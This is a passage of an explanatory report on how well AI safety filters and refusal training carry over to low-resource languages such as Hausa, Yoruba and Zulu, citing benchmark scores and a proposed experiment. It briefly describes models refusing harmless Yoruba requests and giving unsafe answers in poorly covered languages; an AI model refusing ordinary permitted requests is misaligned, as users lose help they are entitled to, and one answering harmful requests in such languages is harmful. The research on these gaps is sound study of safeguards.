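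The larger of two versions averaged 86.3 out of 100 in English on six tests, and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages it had not been trained on. It scored 83.9 in Hausa. In another experiment, a filter trained on Hindi worked about as well in Sindhi as one trained on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). Examples in a related language can apparently replace examples in the target language, at least when both sets are machine translations.

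The averages overstate how well the filter works, because some of the tests contain only harmful requests, and a filter that flags everything gets a perfect score on those. JBB-Behaviors is a more informative test because half of its requests are harmless. Flagging everything would score 66.7 on it. In Hausa, the smaller version of the filter scored 66.4, no better than flagging everything, and the larger one scored 71.5. In English, they scored 70.4 and 78.1.

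All the tests in the 11 languages were also machine-translated. On a set of texts collected from different cultures, the larger version scored 56.8, below the smaller version's 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translated data limits what their results can show.

### A fixed limit or a shortage of data

The gap looks more like a shortage of training data than a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues found the clearest failure in Yoruba, but the template method brought the rate of unsafe answers in that language below 3% in all three models. If the language itself or the models' design prevented refusals in Yoruba, a few thousand examples should not have made so much difference.

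Examples of refusals are the easier part of the missing data to supply, because software can now produce them in dozens of languages. But a model also needs ordinary text written by people to understand requests well enough to refuse the right ones. The rise in refusals of harmless Yoruba requests is what one would expect from a model that has learned to refuse in a language it still understands poorly.

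English safety training probably carries over well to a language that the model already knows from plenty of text, or from a close relative in the same script, and poorly to one like Zulu. Researchers could test this by training one model on refusals in English only and another on the same number of refusals with some in Zulu, then training both on ordinary Zulu text. The template results for Yoruba and Zulu come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are trained on far more text in every language, so they may need fewer examples of refusals in each.
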